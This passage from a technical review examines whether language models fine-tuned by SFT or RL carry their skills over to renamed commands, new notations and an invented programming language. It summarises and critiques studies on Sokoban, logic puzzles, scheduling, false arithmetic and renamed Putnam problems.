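Yu and colleagues describe the result for SFT as a continuous decline under new rules. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the card game and the navigation task, tested the models at more points during training, and found a different pattern. In the card game, the Llama model's accuracy under the test rule rose until about checkpoint 140 and then fell, while its accuracy under the training rule kept improving. The model had learned the output format by checkpoint 50, so Jin and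 colleagues attribute most of the rise after that to better arithmetic.

RL recovered part of the performance the model lost after its peak, but rarely exceeded that peak. RL also helped only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. In that range the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule, so its attempts included enough successes and failures for RL to learn from. Chu and colleagues found a similar limit in V-IRL, where RL could not restore the performance of a model that had gone through too much SFT.

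RL's advantage therefore depends partly on when SFT stops. Early stopping is not an easy remedy, though, because neither the training loss nor the loss on new hands under the old rule shows where the peak is. To find it, a developer would have to test the model under a changed rule.

Researchers have also challenged the slogan outside games. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and found that SFT transferred about as well as RL once both used the same number of sampled answers.

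### Sokoban with renamed moves

Lin and colleagues investigated why SFT models fail when the instructions change. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sokoban puzzles with one box on a six-by-six grid. A search program solved the puzzles to produce 3,981 training examples. In this answer-only version, each example gave a position and the next move, without any reasoning. During play, the model chose one move at a time and had 30 moves to push every box onto a target.

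The researchers then renamed the moves. Besides the digits 1 to 4, they used the letters A to D and a set of arbitrary symbols (`*`, `&`, `1` and `M`). The prompt gave the meaning of each command, and the puzzles were no harder.

Qwen's success rate was 0.98 with the original commands and 0 with each of the three new sets. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the new prompt disrupted its play or it played well but wrote the wrong words.

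One clue was that the models mostly obeyed the new instructions early in training, but the share of their answers that used a permitted command then dropped quickly.

The fake-environment test gives more direct evidence. The prompt gives the model the new commands 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the game accepts only up, down, left and right. If the correct move is to push a box upwards and the model answers "up", the fake environment counts the answer as correct, even though it is invalid under the rules in the prompt.

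Qwen scored 0.93 in the fake environment, close to its 0.98 in the original game, so it was still playing well but ignoring the new names. A model that followed the instructions would answer "1" and score about 0 in the fake environment, however well it played. If Qwen had scored badly in both the renamed game and the fake environment, it would have either lost its ability to find moves or given answers that made sense under neither set of names.

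This result is better explained by the model choosing sound moves but writing them in the wrong notation than by its skill being fully tied to the symbols, which would have left it unable to find the right move. But only the names of the moves changed. The board still showed walls as `#`, boxes as `X` and targets as `O`, so we can't tell whether the model's skill depended on those symbols. The planning models that were given new names for everything failed differently, by repeating irrelevant actions from their training domains.

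### What varied prompts repair

If the model ignores the list of commands because the list never changes, changing it in every example should force the model to read it. In a method they call prompt diversity, Lin and colleagues picked four random words as the commands for each training example and defined them in the prompt. They also trained models on CoT examples, with and without varied prompts, and compared them with models trained by RL. Qwen's success rates in Sokoban are given below. For renamed moves, the figures are the lowest and highest of the three results.

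| Training | Original game | Renamed moves | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| CoT | 1.00 | 0.22–0.80 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| CoT, varied prompts | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0 |
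| RL | 0.90 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0 |

Varied prompts raised success on renamed moves from 0 to between 0.84 and 0.92 and lowered the fake score from 0.93 to 0, as we would expect if the model had started to follow the stated commands. Llama's success rose similarly, from 0 to between 0.85 and 0.91.

Success rates on harder puzzles did not improve. They fell from 0.64 to 0.53 on the larger grid and from 0.35 to 0.33 with two boxes. These drops are weak evidence of harm, because the paper's shorter run of answer-only training scored 0.56 and 0.41 on the same two tests. Combining varied prompts with CoT raised the scores to 0.74 and 0.58.

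Removing a model's dependence on symbols is therefore different from teaching it a stronger procedure. Varied prompts taught Qwen to look up the name of a move, which doesn't help it decide which of two boxes to push first. CoT alone raised the two-box score to 0.57, but the model still solved only 22% of puzzles with the arbitrary symbols. The two gains aren't completely separate, since CoT alone also raised success from 0 to 0.73 with letters and 0.80 with digits. Perhaps a model that writes out its options before answering is more likely to use the commands in the prompt.

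The CoT examples differed from the others in source as well as format. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, generated them after the researchers had trained it with RL on each game. It made 16 attempts at each problem, and the researchers kept the correct ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the quality of the teacher. The success of the best SFT models was also partly due to RL, which matters because the paper presents SFT as an alternative to RL.

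Lin and colleagues also tested the drift explanation by penalising changes to the model during SFT. With the strongest penalty on changes to its parameters, Llama solved between 48% and 67% of puzzles with renamed moves, and its fake score fell to 0. This suggests that drift is part of the problem. However, success in the original game fell to 0.77, and varied prompts gave better results in both the original and renamed games without any penalty. The other penalty, on changes to the model's outputs, is harder to assess for Qwen because two of its rows in the results table match Llama's in every column, which looks like a copying error.

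### The card game is a less tidy case

For General Points, Lin and colleagues trained on 10,000 of the examples from the earlier study, with face cards worth 10, and tested with them all worth 5 or all worth 7. Llama's results were much like those in Sokoban. After answer-only SFT, it solved 71% of hands under the original rule and none under either new rule, with a fake score of 0.68.

Qwen is the exception. It solved 61% of hands under the original rule and 23% and 25% under the new ones, but its fake score was only 0.01. It rarely gave answers that worked with the old values, so the frozen-prompt hypothesis doesn't explain the drop. Training with varied face-card values still raised its scores under the new rules to 71% and 70%. This training may have helped more by giving it practice in applying unfamiliar values than by making it unlearn the old ones.

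The most relevant comparison with Chu and colleagues uses their own test rule, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13.

| Training | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.06 | 0 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| CoT | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CoT, varied prompts | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| RL | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Varied prompts alone made almost no difference here, probably because the hands contained numbers above 10, which never appeared in the ordinary training data. In a separate test with numbers from 14 to 19, answer-only models also solved almost nothing, with or without varied prompts, while CoT brought both models to 0.80. Lin and colleagues conclude that prompt diversity resolves the instruction-following failures in the earlier study. Even if it does, the rule that made those failures famous also requires arithmetic that the models had not learned, and CoT was what helped with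 that.

These results weaken the slogan but don't reverse it. RL used the same fixed prompts as ordinary SFT, yet its fake score was 0 for both models in Sokoban and at most 0.05 in the card game. RL began with ten steps of SFT on CoT examples, so the fairest comparison is with SFT on CoT examples with fixed prompts. For Qwen in Sokoban, the two methods score about the same with letters (0.73 for SFT and 0.76 for RL), SFT scores higher with digits (0.80 and 0.69), and RL scores much higher with arbitrary symbols (0.22 and 0.55). Much of the apparent difference between SFT and RL disappears when models trained either way write out their reasoning.

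Llama's Sokoban results are weak evidence about RL in general, because the RL version solved only 43% of puzzles in the original game. The reward may have contributed to this low score, since a move earned full credit only if it matched the search program's choice, and an equally good alternative counted as a mistake. In the card game, where any correct equation earned full credit, Llama did much better with RL. On five-card hands, the RL version scored 0.37, while no SFT version scored above 0.23.

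The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Lin and colleagues used test results to choose which checkpoint to report. For each method, they reported the one with the best average across all the tests except the fake environment. The choice of checkpoint matters because accuracy under a new rule can rise briefly and then collapse, as it did in most of their runs. The study covers two games and two models of seven and eight billion parameters, and they call for broader tests.

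### Logic puzzles with lying knights

An earlier study found a similar weakness in logic puzzles, but also more transfer than the slogan suggests. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model must work out who is which from what the inhabitants say about one another. If Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knaves, then Ann must be a knight and Bob a knave.

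The researchers altered puzzles from the training set and checked whether the model could still solve them. Some changes affected only the wording, for example by using unusual personal names or by turning knights and knaves into saints and sinners. Others replaced all or part of one person's statement, which changed the solution. The researchers combined the results into a memorisation score,

$$\mathrm{LiMem} = \mathrm{Acc} \times (1 - \mathrm{CR})$$

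where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy on the original puzzles and $\mathrm{CR}$ is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 50 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.4.

Changes to the logic generally hurt performance more than changes to the wording. The models had therefore learned something about these puzzles that still applied when the names changed, but they also relied on remembering answers to particular puzzles. The scores were around 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people.

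Making knaves the truth-tellers and knights the liars had a far larger effect than the other changes of wording. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama's memorisation score was about 0.8. In the flipped version of the example above, the two words also swap places in the statements, so Ann says that Bob is a knight, and Bob says that they are both knights. Ann is still telling the truth, so she is now the knave and Bob is the knight. A model that repeats the original answer, or works out who is lying but still calls the truth-teller a knight, gets both people wrong. Random guessing would solve one in eight three-person puzzles, so accuracy near zero suggests a consistent mistake of this kind.

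The fine-tuned models could handle a new name for a familiar role, but not a familiar word that had been given a different role. Pretraining may be part of the cause. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models already associate knights with honesty, but nothing before fine-tuning would have given the Sokoban models such a strong tendency to answer "up" when the prompt asked for "1".

Training on answers alone, without worked reasoning, still produced considerable transfer between puzzles of different sizes. After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90% of puzzles with four or five people. Llama improved even when every training answer contained at least one mistake. Copying those answers could not explain this improvement, but GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers were wrong.

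Memorisation and generalisation also grew together during SFT. As training continued, the models solved more training puzzles, which raised the memorisation score, but they could still solve a growing share of those puzzles after the puzzles were changed. However, all the transfer was between puzzles of the same type, so a domain template for knights and knaves would explain it just as well as a general ability to reason about truth and lies would.

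## The same reasoning in another notation

Renaming the moves in Sokoban changes only four words, but some researchers rewrite the whole problem, for example as a computer program instead of an English description. They train a model on a procedure in one notation and test it on matching problems in the other. A model that has learned the procedure should keep at least some of its skill. If it doesn't, the cause is harder to find than in Sokoban, because the new notation also changes how easily the model can read the problem, how much of the method the problem reveals, and what the model has to write.

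### One schedule in three notations

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses scheduling problems. In one, someone wants to mow a lawn. Getting the mower out takes 5 minutes. The next steps are checking the fuel (5 minutes) and checking the parts (15 minutes), which can happen at the same time. Starting the mower takes another 5 minutes, and mowing takes an hour. The model has to give the shortest possible time for the whole job.

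A step can start only when every step before it has finished. If step $v$ takes time $d(v)$, its earliest finishing time is

$$F(v) = d(v) + \max_{u \to v} F(u)$$

where $u$ ranges over the steps that must come directly before $v$, and the maximum counts as zero if there are none. For the lawn, this gives 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes, which is the length of the longest chain of steps.

In the graph version, the model is given the durations and a list of which steps lead to which, and it has to find the longest path from start to end. In the code version, it is given a Python function that finds the longest path, together with the function's input, and it has to say what the function returns.

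All three versions have the same solution but require slightly different work. In the English version, the task is to find the shortest time, so the model has to infer that it needs the longest chain. In the graph version, the task is explicitly to find the longest path, and the code version includes the algorithm. Durations in English can also mix hours and minutes, while those in the code are all in minutes. So a model could learn to find longest paths perfectly and still fail in English, because it can't extract the graph from the text or doesn't identify the question as a longest-path problem.

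The researchers used eight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Olmo 2 families, with one to eight billion parameters. They trained each model on 1,364 problems in one notation, then tested it on 225 problems in all three. The four training methods were SFT on answers alone, SFT on worked reasoning from a larger model, SFT on the model's own correct solutions, and RL.

Training on graphs or code usually gave high scores in the same notation but didn't reliably improve scores in English. RL gave the best results in the training notation, but much of its advantage disappeared when the notation changed. A few combinations produced a statistically significant improvement, including the smallest Qwen model trained on its own correct solutions to graph problems. That model still did much worse in other notations than on graphs, and larger models showed the same pattern.

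Lin, Hofmann and colleagues found something similar in mathematics and physics. After training on physics problems written as code, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 59.5% of new problems in code but 28.0% in plain language. Training in plain language raised its plain-language score to 47.5%. In mathematics, the model scored 58.5% in code and 24.0% in plain language after training on code, and 40.5% in plain language after training in plain language.

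Transfer in the other direction looks better, since the model trained on physics in plain language solved 49.0% of the physics problems in code. However, a model trained on mathematics in plain language solved 46.0% of the same problems, so the code versions may be easier. The comparison also lacks scores for the untrained model, which we would need to measure transfer in either direction.

In its written answers, the model trained only on graphs tended to add up all the durations in an English problem, which would give 90 minutes for the lawn. It had learned to find longest paths but didn't identify the English problem as a longest-path problem. In the Sokoban failure, by contrast, the model found the right move but wrote it in the old vocabulary.

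### Graphs first, then English

The skill learned on graphs was still somewhat useful. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues used RL to train the smallest Qwen model first on graphs and then on English. Accuracy on the English test was as follows:

| RL training | English problems solved |
|---|---|
| English, 40 steps | 53.8% |
| English, 80 steps | 69.8% |
| Graphs for 40 steps, then English for 40 | 78.2% |
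| English for 40 steps, then graphs for 40 | 43.1% |
| Code for 40 steps, then English for 40 | 38.2% |
| Graphs and English mixed, 40 steps | 38.2% |

GPT-4o, a far larger model, also scored 78.2% without any training on the task.

Forty steps of training on graphs before the English training added 24 points to the final score, while forty more steps of English added only 16. The model must have learned something from the graphs that it could use in English, but this showed only after practice in English, so a test of immediate transfer alone would not have detected it. On the lawn problem, the model trained only on English followed just the chain through the fuel check and answered 75 minutes. The model that started with graphs listed both chains, compared them and answered 85.

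This is closer to faster learning of a second notation than to restored transfer, since the model still had to train on English problems. The effect also depends heavily on the first notation. Training on code first led to a lower score than 40 steps of English alone. The researchers point out that the model had learned the code version poorly, scoring only 33.8% after 40 steps, so it had less to build on. This doesn't fully explain why the code training lowered the English score.

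The order of training also matters. Training on graphs after English made the model worse at English, as the drift explanation would predict.

The curriculum barely improved plain SFT, which reached 24.9% with graphs first and 24.4% after equally long training on English alone. The model scored 46.2% with RL on graphs followed by SFT on worked English solutions. RL seems important in the second stage, at least for a model this small.

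Evidence from other models and tasks is weaker. Olmo-2-7B scored 63.1% with the curriculum and 61.3% with English alone, a difference of about four problems. The gain was larger, from 43.1% to 56.9%, on a version of the test rewritten in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that was not in the training problems. In mathematics, where the first stage used code, the curriculum raised accuracy from 38.5% to 43.5%, but it made almost no difference in physics.

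Lin, Hofmann and colleagues interpret the successes as analogy, in which the model solves a new problem by matching its structure to that of a few similar ones it has learned. Alternatively, the model may benefit from having seen many moderately similar problems. To compare these explanations, they correlated success on each test problem with two measures: the similarity of its closest matches in training, and the number of training problems above a similarity threshold. After the curriculum, the best correlations were 0.265 for the first measure and 0.245 for the second. Both are weak, and each is the highest of about ten that they tried, so the small difference between them is little evidence for analogy.

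### Inferring a hidden number

In the scheduling study, SFT and RL both failed to transfer a procedure to English. But *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found a clear difference between the two methods. Its problems require a model to work backwards from an observed result to a hidden number, then forwards to a new result.

In one of their word problems, trays of food for an office lunch cost $68 each, less a 14% discount, plus an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the task is to find the cost of eleven. Six discounted trays come to $350.88, which leaves $3.00 in fees, or $0.50 a tray. Eleven trays therefore cost $643.28 plus $5.50, or $648.78. The code version provides a short Python function with a known input, a hidden input and the observed output. The task is to determine what the function could have returned if the known input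 had been different and the hidden one had stayed the same.

The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models on short functions built from if-else statements. For SFT, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model supplied worked solutions. For RL, each Qwen model was rewarded only if it gave exactly the right set of possible outputs. Three tests used code unlike the training functions: longer programs, programs with three hidden inputs, and programs with while loops. The percentages of exactly correct answers were as follows.

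| Model | Short programs (as in training) | Longer programs | Three hidden inputs | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 5.3 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.5B, SFT | 44.4 | 32.0 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.5B, RL | 20.2 | 39.6 | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| 3B, before training | 11.8 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 3B, SFT | 53.2 | 34.7 | 21.6 | 2.2 |
| 3B, RL | 55.2 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 10.5 |
| 7B, before training | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
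| 7B, SFT | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| 7B, RL | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

SFT held up fairly well on longer programs. Vashishtha and colleagues write that its gains shrink on new structures and that it hurts performance in most cases. Their table supports the first claim better than the second. With three hidden inputs, all three SFT models still beat their base models, though the 7B model gained only about five points. With while loops, the 3B and 7B models did slightly worse than before training, but their scores were already so low that they could not fall much further.

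These three tests change the structure of the programs but keep the notation, Python. SFT already lost much of its benefit there, so unfamiliar notation can't be the only obstacle. Domain templates explain these results better. The SFT models had learned a way to solve for one hidden number in a branching program, and it did not extend to loops.

The word problems use different notation but still require a model to infer a hidden number. Before training, the three models solved 9%, 22% and 39% of them. SFT on code improved none of these scores, while RL on code improved all three, with larger gains for larger models.

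To find out why, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, grade the reasoning behind the answers to the code problems. It graded planning (working back to the hidden value, then forward to the new output) separately from the accuracy of the calculations. On the unfamiliar programs, SFT models often abandoned the plan. Some tried every possible hidden value, and others assumed one arbitrarily. RL models usually kept to the plan but made more mistakes in carrying it out, especially with while loops. Their planning therefore partly transferred, despite their low scores in the last column. The grades come from a single model, whose instructions favoured one way of solving the problem.

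RL carried over to plain language here but not reliably in the scheduling experiments, and the reason isn't clear. Perhaps the Qwen models could already turn a simple word problem into arithmetic, so RL only had to teach them to work backwards to a hidden number. In scheduling, the model trained on graphs did not identify the structure of the English problem at all.

The training material may also have contributed to SFT's failure. Long worked solutions can be hard for a small model to learn from, as they were for Ren and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model. The models that *Executable Counterfactuals* tested after training had at most seven billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

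### When training on symbolic logic helps

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* that SFT on symbolic problems can improve results on problems in plain language. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on three kinds of symbolic problem. In deduction problems, the model had to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. In induction problems, it continued a sequence of numbers. In abduction problems, it worked backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true. Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B, wrote the roughly 142,000 worked solutions.

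The researchers then tested the models on tasks in ordinary language, including solving detective puzzles, choosing the most likely explanation of an event, and checking claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. They report scores up to 14.60 points higher than before training.

That figure is the best result among 64 trained models, which covered every combination of two students, two teachers, four training sets (one for each kind of problem and one that mixed them) and four ways of updating or enlarging the model. The typical gain is smaller.

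At first sight, this contradicts the other two studies, but they tested different things.

| | Training material | Models | Plain-language test | Result of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Hofmann and colleagues | 1,364 scheduling problems as graphs or code | Eight, 1B to 8B | The same kind of scheduling problem | Little reliable gain |
| Vashishtha and colleagues | Short programs with a hidden number | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B | Word problems with a hidden number | No gain |
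| Cao and colleagues | Logic formulas and number sequences | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | Varied reasoning tasks | Gains of up to 14.60 points |

All three studies compare a trained model with the same model before training, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain the difference. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues also compare the trained model with one trained directly in English, which is a much harder standard. Cao and colleagues used newer or larger models than most in the other studies, and many more worked solutions.

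The tests probably matter most. The scheduling and hidden-number tests measure whether a particular procedure carries over. But a model can improve at detective puzzles after logic training without using any procedure from the logic problems, for instance because it has learned to reason for longer or to check each option before answering.

The detailed results suggest that something like this happened. Qwen3-8B had its best average on the plain-language tasks, 70.14%, after training on deduction solutions written by the Llama teacher. But this teacher solved only 33% of the deduction problems, and the researchers kept its wrong solutions in the training data. Training on these solutions lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on the symbolic tests in 43 of 48 cases. So Qwen3-8B probably did not become better at symbolic deduction and then apply this skill to ordinary language.

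The kind of logic also made little difference. Qwen3-8B's best averages were 69.49% after training on induction, 69.34% on abduction and 69.04% on all three, each within about a point of the deduction result. Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction transfers best, but differences this small are weak evidence for that. If the gains came from particular forms of inference, we would expect the choice of training problems to matter more. Training another copy of the model on worked solutions of the same length but without logic would show how much of the gain comes from the form of the solutions.

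The three studies are compatible because SFT on symbols can improve a model's plain-language reasoning in general without transferring the specific procedure the model practised.

### Teaching a model false arithmetic

A model that solves a word problem after training on arithmetic might have seen similar problems during pretraining. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, addressed this by teaching models incorrect arithmetic. In one version, addition always gives 2 too many, so 4 + 6 = 12. The training data contained only expressions, about 3,000 of them, written in symbols or in words such as "plus". The test used word problems, such as how many cows a farmer has if he starts with 4 and buys 6 more.

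The answer 12 is wrong, but it is more informative than 10. A model could answer 10 from pretraining alone, whether or not the fine-tuning affected how it solves word problems. It is very unlikely to have learned 12 in pretraining, because texts about farmers and cows follow ordinary arithmetic. The false rule must have come from the fine-tuning, which contained no cows or farmers.

Chen and colleagues describe two ways in which a model might solve such problems. It could first turn the text $x$ into an expression with a function $\phi$, and then evaluate the expression with another function $f$. Its answer would be $f(\phi(x))$. Or it could go directly from text to answer with a single function $h$, learned from many similar texts. Fine-tuning on false expressions replaces $f$ with a false version $f_c$. In a model of the first kind, the cow problem now gives

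$$f_c(\phi(x)) = f_c(4+6) = 12$$

The fine-tuning would not change how a model of the second kind answers word problems, so the model would still answer 10. If the false rule spreads to word problems, that is therefore evidence that the model handles expressions and stories through a shared step.

Another version gave the digits new meanings. Each digit from 2 to 9 stood for the digit before it, 1 stood for 9, and 0 stayed the same. In a problem where a chef divides 35 potatoes equally among 23 dishes, the numbers mean 24 and 12, so each dish gets two potatoes and the model should write "3". Models with three to eight billion parameters scored over 90% on new expressions of the kind they were trained on and generally over 80% on word problems.

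Some models tended to write out the expression before answering. This would have made the test easier, since the written expression looks just like the training data. The researchers therefore included examples that taught the models to give only the answer, so any translation from story to expression had to happen inside the model.

The abstraction may be modest. The word problems came from templates and needed only one operation, so a model could choose it from words like "more" or "equally" without representing the situation in any depth. But when the researchers changed all four operations, the model couldn't rely on the two numbers alone, because adding them gives a different result from dividing them.

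This is the clearest case so far of fine-tuning in one notation affecting another, and it is evidence against the idea that fine-tuned skills always stay attached to the training format. However, the models had already learned to connect stories to arithmetic in pretraining, and fine-tuning changed the arithmetic they then did. The graph-trained scheduling model could not reliably turn English text into a graph, so better graph skills helped it little until it trained on English. Perhaps a new skill spreads to another notation mainly when the base model can already translate between the two. The false rules also spread to images of expressions, to a degree that varied between models. Chen and colleagues suggest that this depends on how the model connects its vision and language components, which fits the same idea.

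### A programming language no model had seen

In the experiments so far, the model had to read a new notation. *Syntax Without Semantics* (Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models problems in ordinary English and asked them to write the solutions in PyLang, a programming language the researchers invented for the study. No model could therefore have learned it in pretraining. PyLang looks much like JavaScript but has no for loops, classes or standard library.

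They fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 2,250 programming problems with PyLang solutions, and separate copies on the same problems with Python solutions. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, without fine-tuning it. Its prompt included a full description of PyLang and example code. Another model then judged whether each pair of solutions used the same algorithm. Its judgments matched those of the majority of three human annotators on 94% of a sample of 50 pairs.

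The last two columns of the table cover only problems that a model solved in Python but not in PyLang. The researchers could not classify some of these, so the two columns don't add up to 100%.

| Model | Solved in PyLang | Solved in Python | Same algorithm in both | Failures of implementation | Failures with a different algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 58.0% | 87.5% | 79% | 75% | 16% |
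| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 47.2% | 63.6% | 51% | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 38.6% | 57.4% | 38% | 27% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 36.1% | 47.7% | 35% | 51% | 30% |

The paper's headline finding, that about 75% of failures involve the right algorithm and a faulty implementation, applies to Sonnet 4.5, a strong model using a language described in its prompt. This is little evidence of what fine-tuning does. Among the three fine-tuned models, the share ranges from 27% to 51%, and two of them failed more often with a different algorithm than with the right one.

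There is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5's difficulty was in expressing its solutions in PyLang. With only the description of the language, it solved 16.5% of problems. Examples of PyLang code and a rule about indexing raised this to 58.0%, although they contained no advice on how to solve any particular problem. The share of problems in which it used the same algorithm as in Python rose only from 75% to 79%. So the model often chose a suitable method even without the examples, and the examples helped it write that method in PyLang.

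In PyLang, though, writing a method down can take a fair amount of reasoning. Python turns the text "407" into a number with a built-in function. PyLang has no such function, so a program must go through the characters one at a time, multiplying the total by ten and adding the next digit. A model that gets this wrong may have chosen the right overall algorithm, but its mistake is more serious than writing "up" instead of "1". The missing functions also make the task harder for a reason unrelated to unfamiliar notation. The fine-tuned models did 36 to 39 points worse in PyLang where Python solutions depended heavily on built-in functions, and still did 12 to 17 points worse where the solutions depended on them little.

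The PyLang scores are impressive despite the gap the researchers emphasise. Before fine-tuning, the 4B and 8B models solved none of the problems in PyLang. After fine-tuning on 2,250 solutions, all three models scored between two-thirds and three-quarters as high in PyLang as in Python. They are unlikely to have learned so much about algorithms from so few examples, especially as the matching Python training did not improve the 4B model's Python score. Much of the knowledge must have come from pretraining and carried over to the new language. The models also solved between 44.5% and 53.5% of simpler utility problems in PyLang, though these were unlike the problems in the fine-tuning data.

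Other kinds of training did not close the gap. RL raised the 8B model's score in PyLang from 38.6% to 41.5% and in Python from 57.4% to 60.2%. The researchers suggest that RL has little to reinforce when a model seldom produces a correct PyLang program. Training the models to fill in missing pieces of code reduced syntax errors in the 32B model but hardly changed how many problems it solved. None of the experiments used much more PyLang data, so part of the gap may exist because the models had seen PyLang 2,250 times but had seen enormous amounts of Python.

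### Nearly identical representations

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues also compared the internal representations of the 8B models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same set of inputs. A value of 1 means the arrangements are identical. CKA between the model fine-tuned on PyLang and the one fine-tuned on Python was between 0.97 and 1.00 at every layer they report. At the last of these layers, CKA with the base model was only 0.63 for the PyLang model and 0.66 for the Python model.

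They take this as evidence that both models arrive at similar strategies and differ only in what they can express, but they note that geometric similarity doesn't guarantee that two networks do the same thing. The models' shared training is a stronger reason for caution. Both started as the same network and trained for the same number of steps on the same problems, so we would expect them to stay similar. Both also learned to respond to a problem with a program, which could explain why they moved away from the base model in the same direction.

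The judge's results also count against this interpretation. The 8B models chose the same algorithm for only 38% of problems, yet their representations were almost identical by CKA, so CKA is too coarse to show whether two models chose the same algorithm. The argument that a model can still reason when it can't express its reasoning depends on Sonnet 4.5's programs. It is much weaker for the fine-tuned models.

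## Renaming tests with and without fine-tuning

GPT-4o's planning programs did much worse with arbitrary names, even though the researchers had not fine-tuned it. A fine-tuned model that fails a renaming test may therefore have had the same weakness before fine-tuning. Most pretraining text uses meaningful names, so a model could learn to rely on them during pretraining. Researchers have to give the base model the same test to find out whether this dependence comes from SFT or pretraining.

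### What the base model's score adds

Let $A_0$ and $R_0$ be the base model's accuracy on the original and renamed problems, and $A_1$ and $R_1$ the accuracy after SFT. Fine-tuning has changed the gap by

$$(A_1 - R_1) - (A_0 - R_0)$$

A fine-tuned model's scores alone can't show whether fine-tuning widened the gap between original and renamed problems. Suppose the model solves 80% of the original problems and 60% of the renamed ones. If the base model solved 60% and 40%, the gap was already 20 points, and fine-tuning helped equally with both. If the base model solved 60% and 58%, fine-tuning widened the gap from 2 points to 20, and most of the new skill depends on the names.

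The change in the gap can mislead when the base model can hardly do the task, because a model that solves 1% of problems can lose at most one percentage point when the names change. A more useful measure is then the fraction of the improvement that carries over to the new names, $(R_1 - R_0)/(A_1 - A_0)$, which is 1 in the first case above and 0.1 in the second.

Most renaming studies test models only as their developers released them. MMLU-SR, a benchmark from 2024, replaced key terms in multiple-choice exam questions with dummy words and supplied their definitions, and models' scores fell. Such results show that released models depend on names, but they don't explain the cause. Most of these models have already been through SFT, and often RL, so the dependence does not necessarily come from pretraining. The results do show how large a drop to expect before further fine-tuning.

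### Renamed variables in competition mathematics

In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) used all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students. They renamed the variables in four ways. In a problem about the volume of a buoy, they gave the radius the helpful name `radius` or the unrelated name `monument`, and gave the volume the misleading name `surfacearea`. The garbled names were strings such as `qzxwvtnp`. In a fifth version, they kept the plan of the proof but changed the problem and its answer, for instance by giving the buoy one cone instead of two.

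Eighteen models attempted each version once. The percentages solved were as follows.

| Version | Average of 18 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3 | 78.4 |
| Helpful names | 27.5 | 75.2 |
| Unrelated names | 25.6 | 74.3 |
| Misleading names | 25.4 | 72.8 |
| Garbled names | 25.1 | 72.9 |
| Changed problem, same plan | 18.3 | 63.5 |

Renaming lowered scores by about three points on average, and by three to six points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the 18 models. Misleading names lowered scores no more than garbled ones did, probably because a Putnam problem states what each variable stands for, so the name adds little information.

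Hao and colleagues also report that, after renaming, models failed 33.8% of the problems they had solved in their original form, averaged over the four kinds of names. The loss was 30.0% even with helpful names, which hardly changed overall accuracy, so the models must have newly solved nearly as many problems as they lost. Much of this is probably chance, since the models had only one attempt at each version. Garbled names raised the loss to 35.7%, 5.7 points more than with helpful names.

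Changing the problem lowered accuracy more than changing the names, which suggests that models have more trouble adapting a plan than reading new symbols. However, some of the changed problems were harder than the originals. Another language model compared the two versions without seeing the scores, and judged 487 of the changed problems harder and 537 equally difficult. On those 537, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, while no kind of renaming lowered accuracy by more than 2.0 points. The difference is in the same direction as on the full set, but much smaller.

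The researchers also had four models retry, with a hint, problems they had solved in the original form but failed after a change. For renamed problems, the opening of an expert's solution helped significantly, but the opening of the model's own earlier solution, translated into the new names, did not clearly help. If the only difficulty were matching new names to a solution the model already had, we might expect the second hint to work. But both hints stopped at the first equation, so the model's own opening may have revealed very little.

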